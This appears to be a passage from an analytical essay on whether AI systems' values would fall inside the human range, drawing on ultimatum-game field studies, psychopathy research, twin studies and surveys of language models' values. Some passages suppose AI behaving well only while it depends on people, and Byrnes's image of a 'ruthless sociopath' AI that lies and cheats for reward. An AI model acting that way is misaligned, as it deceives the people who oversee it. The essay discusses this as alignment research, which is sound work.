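The stronger player will cooperate if w is at least 2/21, which means it needs to care only about a tenth as much for the other player as for itself. Without that concern it would defect. The more it can get alone after cooperation breaks down, the more it has to care for the other player. If it could get 4 in each of those rounds, w would have to be at least 11/21, just over a half.

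When two players are equally strong, a player that cares about the other will make the same choices as one that does not. So if an AI system treats people well while it depends on them, that is little evidence of how it would treat them if it no longer needed them.

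## What keeps human moral codes alike

Shared problems of cooperation may explain why moral codes resemble one another, but something in people has to make them adopt the solutions. It could be mostly inherited or mostly learned. If inherited drives such as sympathy and anger keep human values similar, an AI system without those drives may develop values outside the human range. Its values may stay within that range if the similarity comes mainly from learning and the system takes in the same lessons.

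The inheritance hypothesis predicts that judgments closely tied to our drives will vary little between societies, and that people born with weaker drives will depart from their society's code however well they are taught it. The learning hypothesis predicts that judgments will vary with upbringing, and that people with unusual emotions but an ordinary upbringing will judge much as their neighbours do.

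Human moral codes could be alike because of inherited biology or because of upbringing, and their similarity alone can't show which. Curry and colleagues found praise for cooperation in 60 societies, which fits both explanations, because children everywhere inherit similar brains and grow up among adults who have to cooperate. Better evidence comes from people who have similar brains but different upbringings, or similar upbringings but different emotional responses.

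### Dividing money in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player a sum of money and asks them to offer part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. The players are anonymous to each other and play only once. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

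In the ultimatum game, university students offer 40% to 45% of the money on average and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Jerusalem and Ljubljana played in much the same way, so researchers seemed to have found a universal sense of fairness. But in 1996, the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon made much lower offers and accepted nearly all of them.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, followed this up in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The 564 pairs played for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about 25% to 58% of the money, and often resembled how people shared in daily life.

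| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Related custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | Not tested with real offers | Whaling crews divide each catch into fixed shares |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give up their own share of the meat |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a large gift creates a debt |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat partly for fear of gossip and exclusion |
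| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families cooperate little with outsiders |

The Au sometimes refused offers of more than half, which makes sense if a generous gift puts the receiver under an obligation.

Two features of a society predicted its average offer. One was how much people gained by working with others outside their immediate family, which the researchers ranked as C. The other, M, combined rankings for market trade, settlement size and political complexity. The best-fitting equation was:

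average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × C + 0.012 × M

The equation predicts an offer of 52% for Lamalera (C = 7, M = 9) and 34% for the Machiguenga (C = 1, M = 4.5). That order is correct, but the actual gap was larger. Together, the two measures accounted for 47% of the variation between societies. A player's age, sex, wealth and schooling predicted little once the researchers knew the player's group.

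These rankings were rough. The field researchers made them by standing in a line and swapping places until each agreed that their society ranked between its neighbours. They also couldn't tell whether trade makes people fairer or fair-minded people find it easier to trade.

Differences in method are unlikely to explain the results. When the same researcher used the same procedure with three groups, the Machiguenga offered 26% on average, the Mapuche of Chile 34% and students in Los Angeles 48%. In Ecuador, the Achuar and the Quichua live together and often intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. The researchers paired players from the two groups at random, so both faced the same risk of refusal. Neighbours who intermarry are unlikely to differ much in their inherited drives, so the gap between their offers is good evidence for learning.

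A selfish player might offer half to avoid a refusal, so an offer reflects more than a person's values. The dictator game removes this motive because the second player has to accept. Three of the societies also played it, and average gifts were 20% among the Hadza, 31% among the Orma of Kenya and 32% among the Tsimane of Bolivia. Few or none of these players kept everything.

No society fully matched the prediction that people would act selfishly, and average offers in the ultimatum game all fell within about a third of the possible range. Inherited drives may set these limits, but so could a shared need to cooperate. Henrich and colleagues think people evolved an ability to learn the preferences that suit their society, and then come to value those preferences for their own sake. On this account, the differences between societies come from learning, which depends on that inherited ability.

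People may also learn something narrower than a general level of generosity. In another of the experiments, players contribute to a common fund, which the Orma recognized as their own *harambee*, a collection for projects such as a school. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in the experiment. They did not make higher offers in the ultimatum game, which no one associated with a harambee.

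### Accidents and intentions

Generosity with money might seem easy for culture to change, while many researchers expected the distinction between deliberate and accidental harm to be more fixed. Even eight-month-old infants respond to whether someone meant to help or harm, but most of the evidence came from large industrialized societies.

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. Participants heard short stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate, and in others it was an accident, such as picking up a bag that looked like one's own. Other versions gave the person a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated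 how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Across all ten societies, intention or motive made the odds of a judgment one point harsher about five times as high. If those odds were 1 to 4 for an accident, for example, they would be 5 to 4 for a deliberate act, a rise in probability from 20% to 56%. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine, but there was no significant overall effect on Yasawa in Fiji or among the Himba of Namibia. People generally considered poisoning a well the most harmful of the acts, but people on Yasawa and among the Himba and the Hadza judged it about as harshly when it was an accident as when it was deliberate.

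Every society studied judged a blow much less harshly if the person was defending himself, or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes made judgments much milder in the two Western societies but made no difference on Yasawa. No society excused a man who hit someone weak because he sincerely believed it would toughen the victim up.

People on Yasawa may still be able to take reasons into account. Barrett and colleagues note that some Pacific societies have norms against speculating about other people's minds, which could stop people from using this ability. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a similar case in Madagascar. People there expect disaster to follow incest even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But they understand that an unwitting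 couple is less to blame. They also worry about what incest does to society, which is a separate question from blame.

*How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a critical commentary on Barrett's study, adds that attention to intentions can be universal and still appear differently across cultures. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some situations only by actions and outcomes. For example, a driver in Los Angeles who did not mean to speed still gets a fine. The ability to consider intentions may therefore be inherited, while culture determines when and how much intentions matter.

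*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found a pattern that changed less between cultures. There was substantial evidence that adults condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approves of it. This might be an inherited bias, or people everywhere might learn it because they have more to gain from objecting to a wrong close to home.

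### People with weaker emotional responses

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, dishonesty, lack of guilt and poor impulse control. People with these traits usually grow up hearing the same moral lessons as everyone else, so they can help show what ordinary emotions contribute to morality. The comparison is imperfect because both genes and upbringing affect psychopathy, and researchers disagree about which emotional responses are missing.

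If moral judgment depends heavily on feeling for others, psychopathic people should judge very differently from other people. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies asked whether it was acceptable to push a man off a bridge to stop a train from killing five others. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to such dilemmas and at 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning. It therefore accounted for under 3% of the variation in answers to the dilemmas (0.16 squared). Even this may be too high, since the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

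In a smaller set of studies, people reported which concerns they thought relevant to morality. People who were more psychopathic gave somewhat less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and slightly less to fairness, purity and authority.

One explanation is that psychopathic people know what is wrong but care less about it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that people with stronger psychopathic traits made different choices about what they would do themselves, but similar judgments about what was right. This fits the learning hypothesis for judgments and the inheritance hypothesis for motives.

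Some researchers think the usual dilemmas miss real differences in judgment. A person might push a man off a bridge to save five others because they care a lot about the five, or because they don't mind killing him. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that separates these reasons by varying whether the action's benefits outweigh its harms and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. Studies consistently find that psychopathic people are less sensitive to the norms, but findings about their sensitivity to consequences are less consistent.

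The dilemmas may also be too abstract, since someone can learn "do not kill" as a rule and apply it without feeling anything. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that questions should isolate judgments about causing distress, and reports that psychopathy does affect those judgments.

An older test asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that a teacher can permit talking in class but cannot make it acceptable to pull someone's hair. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychologist James Blair found in a small sample that psychopaths did not reliably make this distinction and tended to say that no authority could make any of the acts acceptable. This is surprising for people thought to lack a conscience, but they may have been trying to look good. The test is also questionable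 because ordinary adults in the seven-society study became more lenient when a local authority approved.

Researchers even disagree about whether psychopathic people lack empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarizes a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, who examined 66 studies of people assessed with the standard psychopathy checklist. Of 1,672 reported effects, 89% were not statistically significant, and that share was even higher in the larger studies, which are less likely to miss real effects. The reviewers found little evidence of a difference in empathy.

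That count does not rule out a difference. If psychopathy had no effect on empathy, about 5% of the results, or 84, should have been significant by chance, but 182 were. The reviewers suspect that flexible analysis produced many of the extra ones. The review also combined several abilities, and many of its tests only asked people to recognize emotions in faces. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* distinguishes understanding what someone feels from sharing the feeling. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* links impaired empathy especially to callousness, which is only one part of a total psychopathy score.

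The evidence on judgments is firmer than the evidence on feelings. People whose emotional responses are probably unusual can learn to give mostly ordinary moral judgments, which suggests that a language model could too. But these judgments may reveal little about what will motivate someone to act. Courts already face this problem. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* notes that the law in many places distinguishes knowing that an act is forbidden from appreciating that it is wrong, and that a manipulative person's statements are poor evidence of appreciation. The comparison with AI is limited because a psychopathic person still has human anger and desires for money and status, which a model that lacked sympathy might also lack.

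### What twin studies can show

Twin studies look at ordinary variation in values. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. A simple estimate of heritability is:

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

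Suppose that twins are scored on how much weight they give to tradition, and the correlation between twins' scores is 0.45 for identical twins and 0.27 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.36, so genetic differences account for 36% of the variation in scores. Twin studies usually find that genes account for a moderate share of the differences in people's values.

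Heritability measures only how much of the difference between people comes from genes. It leaves out whatever everyone inherits, so the 36% figure doesn't mean that values are 36% inherited and 64% learned. Heritability also depends on how varied people's surroundings are. Suppose that genes contribute 2 units of variance to a value and surroundings contribute 6, which makes heritability 2/8, or 25%. If schools then teach every child the same moral lessons and the variance from surroundings falls to 2, heritability rises to 50%, even though learning matters as much as before.

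A twin study in one country cannot detect the effect of a culture that all its participants share. Researchers who studied only Machiguenga twins, for example, could not explain why the Machiguenga offered half as much money as the whalers of Lamalera.

Comparisons between AI systems could mislead in the same way. If developers trained ten systems of different designs on the same text, design would account for nearly all the differences between them, but the text might still be the main reason for the values they shared.

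### Can genes specify a value?

Even if inherited drives matter, it is unclear how genes could make anyone care about something as abstract as justice or death. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that they cannot do so directly. Genes can specify a simple circuit, such as the one that makes a baby blink. But people learn the concept of death, and the brain cells that come to represent it are probably not in a predictable place, so the genome has no direct way to attach fear to it. Turner thinks such values grow out of simpler inherited rewards and a great deal of learning.

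The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied with a critique from behaviour genetics, the field that produces twin studies. He thinks the heritability of values is evidence against Turner's picture. He also argues that genes only have to guide development so that a useful response reliably appears in the surroundings our ancestors usually had. They don't have to find a concept in an adult brain. We can't follow every step by which genes build a hand either, but we accept that they build one. Miller describes the extra eyes that jumping spiders use to detect predators behind them as one way for a body to encode a fear of death.

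Turner accepts that evolution shaped people to avoid danger and favour their own group. He argues that evolution could select genes for brains that tend to develop these attitudes, but could not specify a circuit that becomes active only when someone thinks about death. He adds that the many dangers animals avoid cannot settle the question, because we rarely notice the dangers evolution did not equip them to avoid. He imagines frogs that learn to predict where a dangerous current will be but never evolve a fear of it, because the current has no distinctive look or feel.

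Heritability does not settle the dispute either. A gene that made someone slightly more sensitive to disapproval could affect their adult politics through years of learning, and the effect would appear as heritable in a twin study. Miller's argument therefore counts against the view that genes have no influence on values, but Turner can accept that genes influence values a great deal.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it learned as brains do, gives a more detailed account of the inherited part. He proposes that the brain has a built-in "sympathy reward" for the happiness of people we regard as friends, and an "approval reward" for believing that someone we like or admire thinks well of us. Genes could supply crude detectors for faces, human voices and soft touch, and learning would extend the response from there,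 so genes would not need to specify a concept of kindness. Family members reliably trigger these detectors and bacteria reliably don't, but people differ about cases in between, such as flies.

Turner says his view owes an enormous amount to Byrnes's. They agree that learning fills in the content, while Byrnes and Miller both emphasize how much depends on what evolution supplied. If approval reward exists, it could also help explain the ultimatum-game results. Byrnes gives the example of a child who becomes proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children admire it. Similarly, a child in Lamalera might become proud of dividing things exactly, and an Aché hunter of giving his meat away. The same drive would then produce different codes in different societies, but a concern for following some code in nearly all of them.

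Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI without such drives would be a "ruthless sociopath" that would lie and cheat whenever that brought more reward. Sympathy alone would not be enough, since a powerful system that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He thinks approval reward counteracts this in people by making them proud to be honest and to respect what others want. He is unsure whether approval reward would still do this in a system too powerful to ever be caught lying. He says some of his own honesty comes from imagining the shame of getting caught.

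If Turner is right, evolution never built human values directly into anyone, so developers are less handicapped than they seem by being unable to write those values into a network. Whether a network acquires similar values would depend on the lessons and rewards it gets in training. If Miller is right, human values depend on many specialized adaptations, and the text that people with those adaptations have written may be a poor substitute for them. A model trained on that text could then agree with us on familiar questions but diverge on those the text barely covers.

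Byrnes's argument applies less directly to language models, because it is about a system that learns its goals mainly from rewards. Pretraining can teach a language model to act like people who feel sympathy and want approval, without giving the model either drive. But the more its behavior comes from the rewards of post-training, the more it matters whether anything in those rewards influences its behavior as sympathy and the desire for approval do in people.

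## What one species can tell us about other minds

The Machiguenga, the whalers of Lamalera and people with psychopathic traits all have human brains, yet writers on both sides use the differences between such people to judge how far AI could diverge. Yudkowsky thinks human variety is small and expects AI to go far beyond it, while Pope thinks human variety already covers more of the range of AIs developers could soon build than one would expect. Both views raise the question of whether human history is a fair reference class, a set of past cases that can indicate what a new case will be like.

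### Choosing a reference class

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and cycles to work will live to 61. Perhaps 93% of men his age reach 61, compared with 85% of those who smoke and 96% of those who cycle. He belongs to all three groups, so the insurer gets a different answer depending on which one it uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many of them thought it was a problem only for people who define probability as the frequency of an outcome in some group. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects rival theories, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. He thinks a probability always depends on how we describe the case, so the man has one chance of reaching 61 as a smoker and another as a cyclist, and the insurer still has to decide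 which description to use.

A new AI system also fits several descriptions, such as a product of human culture or a mind that never evolved, and these two suggest very different values. Garfinkel has the impression that some people who worry about AI start from near a 50% chance of disaster and want evidence before lowering it. He starts from a low figure and wants evidence before raising it. He says it is very unclear how anyone should choose a starting figure.

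A reasonable test of whether past cases are a good guide to a new one is whether a similar process produced them. An insurer should ask whether a man smokes, because smoking affects how long people live, but can ignore his surname. For values, the relevant process is the one that gave the agent its values. Whether a class of cases is a fair comparison also depends on what it is used to predict. Human families are a good guide to how far a child's values will depart from the parents', but a poor guide to what a termite wants.

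### Differences within a kind and between kinds

A "kind" here means a set of minds that share a basic design. An Aché hunter and a Machiguenga farmer are different minds of the same kind. The difference between two kinds is the distance between their averages, and it can have entirely different causes from the differences within each kind.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 in a reply to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued that because genes explain much of the variation in IQ among white Americans, they probably also explain part of the average gap between white and Black Americans. The philosopher Ned Block retells Lewontin's example in *How heritability misleads about race* (1995). A grower takes two handfuls of seed from one bag of ordinary corn and raises one in a good nutrient solution and the other in a poor one, keeping conditions uniform within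 each group. Genes then cause all the differences in height within each group, so heritability is 100%, but the difference between the groups comes entirely from the nutrients.

Upbringing explains much of the variation in values among people, whose brains hardly vary in design. It doesn't follow that upbringing would also explain most of the gap between people and another kind of mind. In another of Block's examples, which is closer to this case, a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich grow up in very different surroundings. The heritability of IQ among them would be zero, because they all have the same genes.

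Jensen answered Lewontin that high heritability within two groups at least makes a genetic difference between them more likely. Someone could argue in the same way that if upbringing changes human values a great deal, values are probably easy to change, so other minds will differ widely from us. Block at first allows this kind of guess only for someone who knows nothing else about the groups, and eventually rejects it even then. His example is height, which depends partly on surroundings in both sexes. Women are shorter than men, but it would be wrong to guess that they grow up in worse conditions for growth. We also have other evidence about IQ, such as the 21-point rise in average Dutch scores between 1952 and 1982, which shows how strongly surroundings can affect them. For AI, we know that developers train language models on human text, which is better evidence than a guess from human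 variety.

Measuring the differences between groups takes more than one group. For identified genes such as those for blood types, Lewontin's figures put about 85% of human genetic variation within ethnic groups, 8% between ethnic groups of the same race and 7% between races. He could calculate the last two figures only because he had several groups to compare. The same is true of minds. Let m₁ to mₖ be the average values of k kinds of mind, and m̄ the mean of those averages. The usual estimate of the variance between kinds is:

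[(m₁ − m̄)² + … + (mₖ − m̄)²] / (k − 1)

With only one kind of mind, m̄ equals m₁, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Data on another thousand human societies would improve the estimate of how much people differ from one another, but the estimate of how much kinds of mind differ would still be undefined.

Even a second species would tell us little about how much values vary between kinds of mind. Suppose we found one whose values had evolved independently of ours, and assumed that the average values of different kinds follow a bell curve. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between kinds would run from about 0.45 to 32 times our estimate.

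### How much the human record would have to pass on

Suppose, using invented numbers, that values lie on a single scale, that the standard deviation among people is 1, and that the averages for different kinds of mind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the averages of two unrelated kinds has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50 and a standard deviation of about 7. If human values also follow a bell curve, only about one person in 780 billion would be that far from the human average in a given direction, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

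A language model is not unrelated to people, because it learned from what they wrote. Let ρ be the correlation between the two averages, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. The typical difference between them is then:

√(50 × (1 − ρ))

| Correlation | Typical difference, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 0.998 | 0.3 |

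With a correlation of 0.98, the average AI system would be one human standard deviation from the average person, and about one person in six would be further from the average in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.9, which would count as very strong in most social research, only about one person in 80 would be further out than the average system.

Much of the dispute about AI values concerns how high this correlation is. Grace's claim that errors in learned values are on the scale of human differences implies that it is high. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system without a human brain would miss much of what matters, which implies that it is lower. Measuring it directly would require letting many species evolve, training a system on each one's writings and comparing each species with its system. Human history provides evidence about only one species, and not about the system it would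 be paired with.

The correlation required also depends on the standard deviation between kinds, which is just as uncertain. If the standard deviation were 1 rather than 5, a correlation of 0.5 would bring the typical difference down to 1. If it were 20, the correlation would have to be 0.99875.

A single correlation for all values can also mislead. Suppose nine of ten independent values have a correlation of 0.98, and the tenth, which people rarely write about, has a correlation of 0. The squared difference is typically 1 on each of the nine and 50 on the tenth, so the overall distance is √59, or about 7.7. The neglected value accounts for 85% of the squared distance, yet the system would look very close to people in a survey that left it out.

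### Five candidates

Human societies are only one of the classes that people have used to predict what AI systems will value.

| Class | Source of values | Main difference from AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Human societies | Culture acting on human brains | The learner always has a human brain |
| Children learning a culture | Examples, rewards and inherited drives | Children start with human drives |
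| Other social animals | Natural selection and some learning | They learn nothing from human writing |
| Evolution's shaping of humans | Selection for reproduction | It gives no examples to copy |
| Earlier AI models | Pretraining and post-training | Later training may change |

Human societies can show how much a learner's values depend on its culture. A commenter on Garfinkel's post points out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel agrees that such differences can last. The example suggests that a model's values could depend a good deal on whose writing it learns from, but it doesn't show what would happen if the learner were not human.

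The same gap limits what we can learn from children. A child learns a moral code from examples and correction, much as a model does in training, but the child starts with human drives. Studies of psychopathy involve only slightly different learners, since psychopathic people still have most of those drives.

Other social animals provide several kinds of mind. Wolves and honeybees, for example, both live in groups but differ greatly from each other in how they treat relatives and rivals. But researchers can observe only what the animals do, and Darwin had to imagine what a bee with a conscience would think. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, expects that if moral thought had evolved in some distantly related species, its moral outlook would differ from ours in fundamental ways that suited its form of life. That may well be right, but an AI system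 learns its outlook from records of human life.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on human evolution to argue that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. Garfinkel calls this case "a single datapoint" and says it differs from AI in many important ways. Evolution has more in common with post-training by reward than with pretraining, because natural selection provides no examples to imitate. Counting every species separately would provide millions of cases, but few species have anything we would call a moral code.

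Earlier AI models pass the test best. They are the only class that includes systems that learned from human writing without having human brains, so only they offer a direct estimate of how far such systems are from people. Developers can also change the training and see what happens to the models' values, which nobody can do with human history. With enough cases, even rare failures show up, such as the computer-generated face made of neon green goo that Grace once saw.

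This class goes out of date quickly, however. Garfinkel warned that the systems people were observing would probably be very different from future ones, and his example was programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. Language models have since become the usual evidence, and more training by reward could make them a poor guide to their successors. There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be, since many models learned from the same web pages. If n models all correlate with one another at r, then for estimating an average they are worth about this many independent ones:

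n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten models that correlate at 0.9 are therefore worth about 1.1.

### Do imagined minds count?

Philosophers have debated whether a merely possible moral disagreement should weaken our confidence in our moral knowledge as much as an actual one. A similar question arises about AI values, because someone might infer that our own values are arbitrary from the fact that we can imagine a mind that wants only paperclips.

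In *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, Rach Cosker-Rowland describes an actual disagreement between two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic. They work out what each diner owes for a meal, and one gets $35 while the other gets $40. Both should suspend judgment, because neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake. But if nineteen in twenty of the other diners had also got $35, the friend who got $35 could stay confident. Cosker-Rowland concludes that we should suspend a belief when our epistemic peers, meaning people as likely to be right as we are, split fairly evenly over it (between 40/60 and 60/40) and are about equally confident.

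We can't poll imagined diners, because for every one who gets an answer of $40, we can imagine another who gets $35. The blog post *ideal disagreement* (2010) makes a similar point with thermometers. If your thermometer gives a different reading from mine, I have a reason to doubt mine, but merely imagining a different reading gives me no such reason.

The post argues that this contrast disappears in the ideal cases that interest moral philosophers, where neither party has made an error of fact or reasoning. An actual disagreement is useful partly as a sign that someone has made a mistake. If we stipulate that nobody has, it makes little difference whether the person who disagrees exists.

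In 1987, William Tolhurst used such cases to build an argument that no moral belief is justified, at least if moral beliefs are about objective facts. Tersman reviews the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tolhurst assumes that a belief is justified only if nobody could match the believer in every way that bears on getting the answer right and still reject it. But for any moral belief, there could apparently be someone with the same factual beliefs and reasoning skill who rejects it. A defender of moral knowledge could reply that this person lacks a special ability to recognize moral truth, or that the same evidence can reasonably support different conclusions. Tolhurst considered his argument inconclusive.

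Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The significance of significant fundamental moral disagreement*, gives another reason to take possible disagreement seriously. If there are moral facts, some possible agent must be able to discover them, so the disagreements agents would have in ideal conditions bear on which moral facts there are.

Mogensen starts from the unease people feel when they learn that a belief depends on some arbitrary feature of their background, as when a devout person realizes that they would have had another religion if they had grown up elsewhere. He argues that if such a discovery should weaken the belief, it does so because of what it reveals about disagreement. This connects two challenges to our moral beliefs, that evolution explains them and that other people reject them. Tersman (2015) notes in *Debunking and Disagreement* that philosophers often treat these challenges separately.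 Mogensen thinks a merely possible disagreement can count against a belief if it is absent only by accident. That seems right in some cases, since a theory would be no better supported if a plague had killed everyone who rejected it.

Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, replies that if every possible critic counted, we could never settle anything. Two experts might find evidence that resolved their dispute, but there could always be another critic who rejected it. Klenk therefore counts only peers, and argues that humans who had evolved differently would not include any peers who reject our most basic moral beliefs. If human evolution had gone slightly differently, people would still have thought that pain is usually bad. If it had gone very differently, people might have been like Darwin's bees and felt good about killing their children. But they would also have had different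 moral intuitions. Klenk treats intuitions as evidence, so these people would not be our peers, because they would be judging from different evidence.

The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks, because Klenk defines a slightly different history as one in which people resemble societies that anthropologists have already described. The second half depends on what makes someone a peer. Mogensen does not require peers to have the same evidence, and thinks we should treat our imagined counterparts' intuitions as being as likely as ours to be a good guide to the truth. If neither we nor the bee-people can show whose intuitions are reliable, it is hard to see why the difference between our intuitions and theirs should reassure us.

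An imagined paperclip maker is a weaker challenge than the bee-people. Klenk says two parties disagree only if they understand a claim in the same way and one accepts it while the other rejects it or suspends judgment. The bee-people believe they have a duty to kill their brothers. A paperclip maker need not believe that paperclips are good or that anyone ought to make them, so it could have very different values without disagreeing with us about anything.

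Such a mind shows that a value is not inevitable for every possible agent. But a value is arbitrary only if it could easily have been different, and imagining such a mind doesn't show that. Block warns against calculating heritability across merely possible species, because every trait is heritable relative to some range of them. Likewise, every value varies across some range of imaginable minds. To say that a value could easily have been different, we need to know which minds a real process was likely to produce, and that brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

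An AI system that rejected one of our moral beliefs would be more like the friend who got $40. We would have to ask whether it was as likely as we are to be right. A million copies of it would still count as one dissenting opinion, just as nineteen diners who copied a friend's answer would not have checked the sum. Agreement from such a system would also be weaker evidence than it seems. If you set your thermometer to match mine, their later agreement is poor evidence that either is accurate.

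## Where current AI models fall relative to people

Researchers can give language models the same questionnaires and dilemmas they give people, and use the answers to estimate displacement and spread directly. Most find that models' answers are more alike than people's, but they disagree about how far the typical model is from the typical person.

### 106 models and 95,000 people

Zhang and colleagues released the largest comparison in September 2026. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 23 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and 83 open models, which anyone can download. To see how much the answers depended on the setting, they asked each question in 625 imagined situations that combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, danger to the community and social rank.

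Each answer is converted to a number from 0 to 1. On the importance of friends, for example, "very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. A respondent's score on each of the ten Schwartz values is the average of their answers to the related questions. Each person is therefore a point with ten coordinates, and a country is a cloud of points, as is a model that answers in many situations.

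With ten values instead of one, the earlier formula for the 2-Wasserstein distance gives the distance W between a model's cloud and a country's:

W² = |μₘ − μₕ|² + Tr(Σₘ + Σₕ − 2(Σₘ^½ Σₕ Σₘ^½)^½)

Here μₘ and μₕ are the average scores of the model and the country. The first term still measures displacement, by adding up the squared differences between these averages on the ten values. Σₘ and Σₕ are tables that record how much the scores vary on each value and how scores on different values vary together, and Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. The second term is zero if the two clouds have the same size and shape.

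The two most different countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from their nearest country, and displacement made up about 91.9% of the gap (measured as W²). Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country.

Dividing a distance by √10 gives the typical difference on each of the ten values. GPT-5's average answers were 0.974 from the average person's, or about 0.31 per value, which is almost one step on the question about friends. The two most different countries differ by at most 0.15 per value, less than half a step.

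The finding about variation comes from comparing many people, who each answered once, with a single model that answered repeatedly. One person who answered in 625 situations might also give less varied answers than a whole country. To see whether models differ less than people do, we have to compare different models with one another.

| | Distance from the average person |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
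| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.138 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Some leading models differ from each other more than two people typically do, although Zhang and colleagues describe a "highly concentrated" core of values that advanced models share. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the average person and Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.608, so the two models must be at least 0.897 apart. The average distance between people is 0.527. Zhang and colleagues' description may fit OpenAI's models, which all lie at similar distances from people.

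### At the edge or outside?

Zhang and colleagues describe models as at the edge of human values in some passages and outside them in others. The two descriptions are based on different comparisons.

The word "outside" is accurate for the distances between countries. But a country's average doesn't show the disagreements among its people, and two people are on average further apart (0.527) than the two most different countries (0.484). For example, if every country's average score for tradition were between 4 and 6, while individuals scored anything from 0 to 10, a model that scored 8 would be outside the range of countries but would have the same score as many people.

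Compared with individual people, models fall at the edge of the human range. Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey's respondents into five groups with similar values. Most of the leading models were closest to the rarest group, which they call Dynamic Challengers. This group makes up 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Its centre is 0.691 from the average person, so Claude Opus 4.6 is no further out than many real people. Zhang and colleagues place this group outside the natural range of human values, but that cannot be literally true because it includes about a tenth of the people surveyed.

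They also drew a two-dimensional map on which closed models appear just outside the human cluster. Maps of this kind keep similar points together but distort longer distances, so the gap is weak evidence. To know whether GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro is outside the human range, we would need to count how many of the 95,000 respondents lie as far out in the same direction. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that most models differ from the average person by more than whole countries differ from each other, but some of these models still fall among individual people.

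The same map gives a rough idea of what post-training does. Zhang and colleagues compared 24 open models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after post-training. Post-training brought 11 of them closer to the average person and moved 13 further away, so its effect was not consistent. Many of the models were already some way from people beforehand.

### Choices in everyday dilemmas

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found much less displacement. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and used two language models to write possible actions, each expressing a different Schwartz value. People and models then chose among four actions at a time. In one request, a mother is upset because her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, which will have a bouncy castle. She could insist on being consulted in future,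 propose a meeting to review what they had agreed, focus on the child's fun, or remind him of the family's traditions.

Huang and colleagues recorded how often each respondent chose each of the ten values. The results for every pair of the five American and five Chinese models they tested correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 Americans, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79, meaning nearly opposite priorities, to 0.98. Yet the average person and the average model correlated at 0.99.

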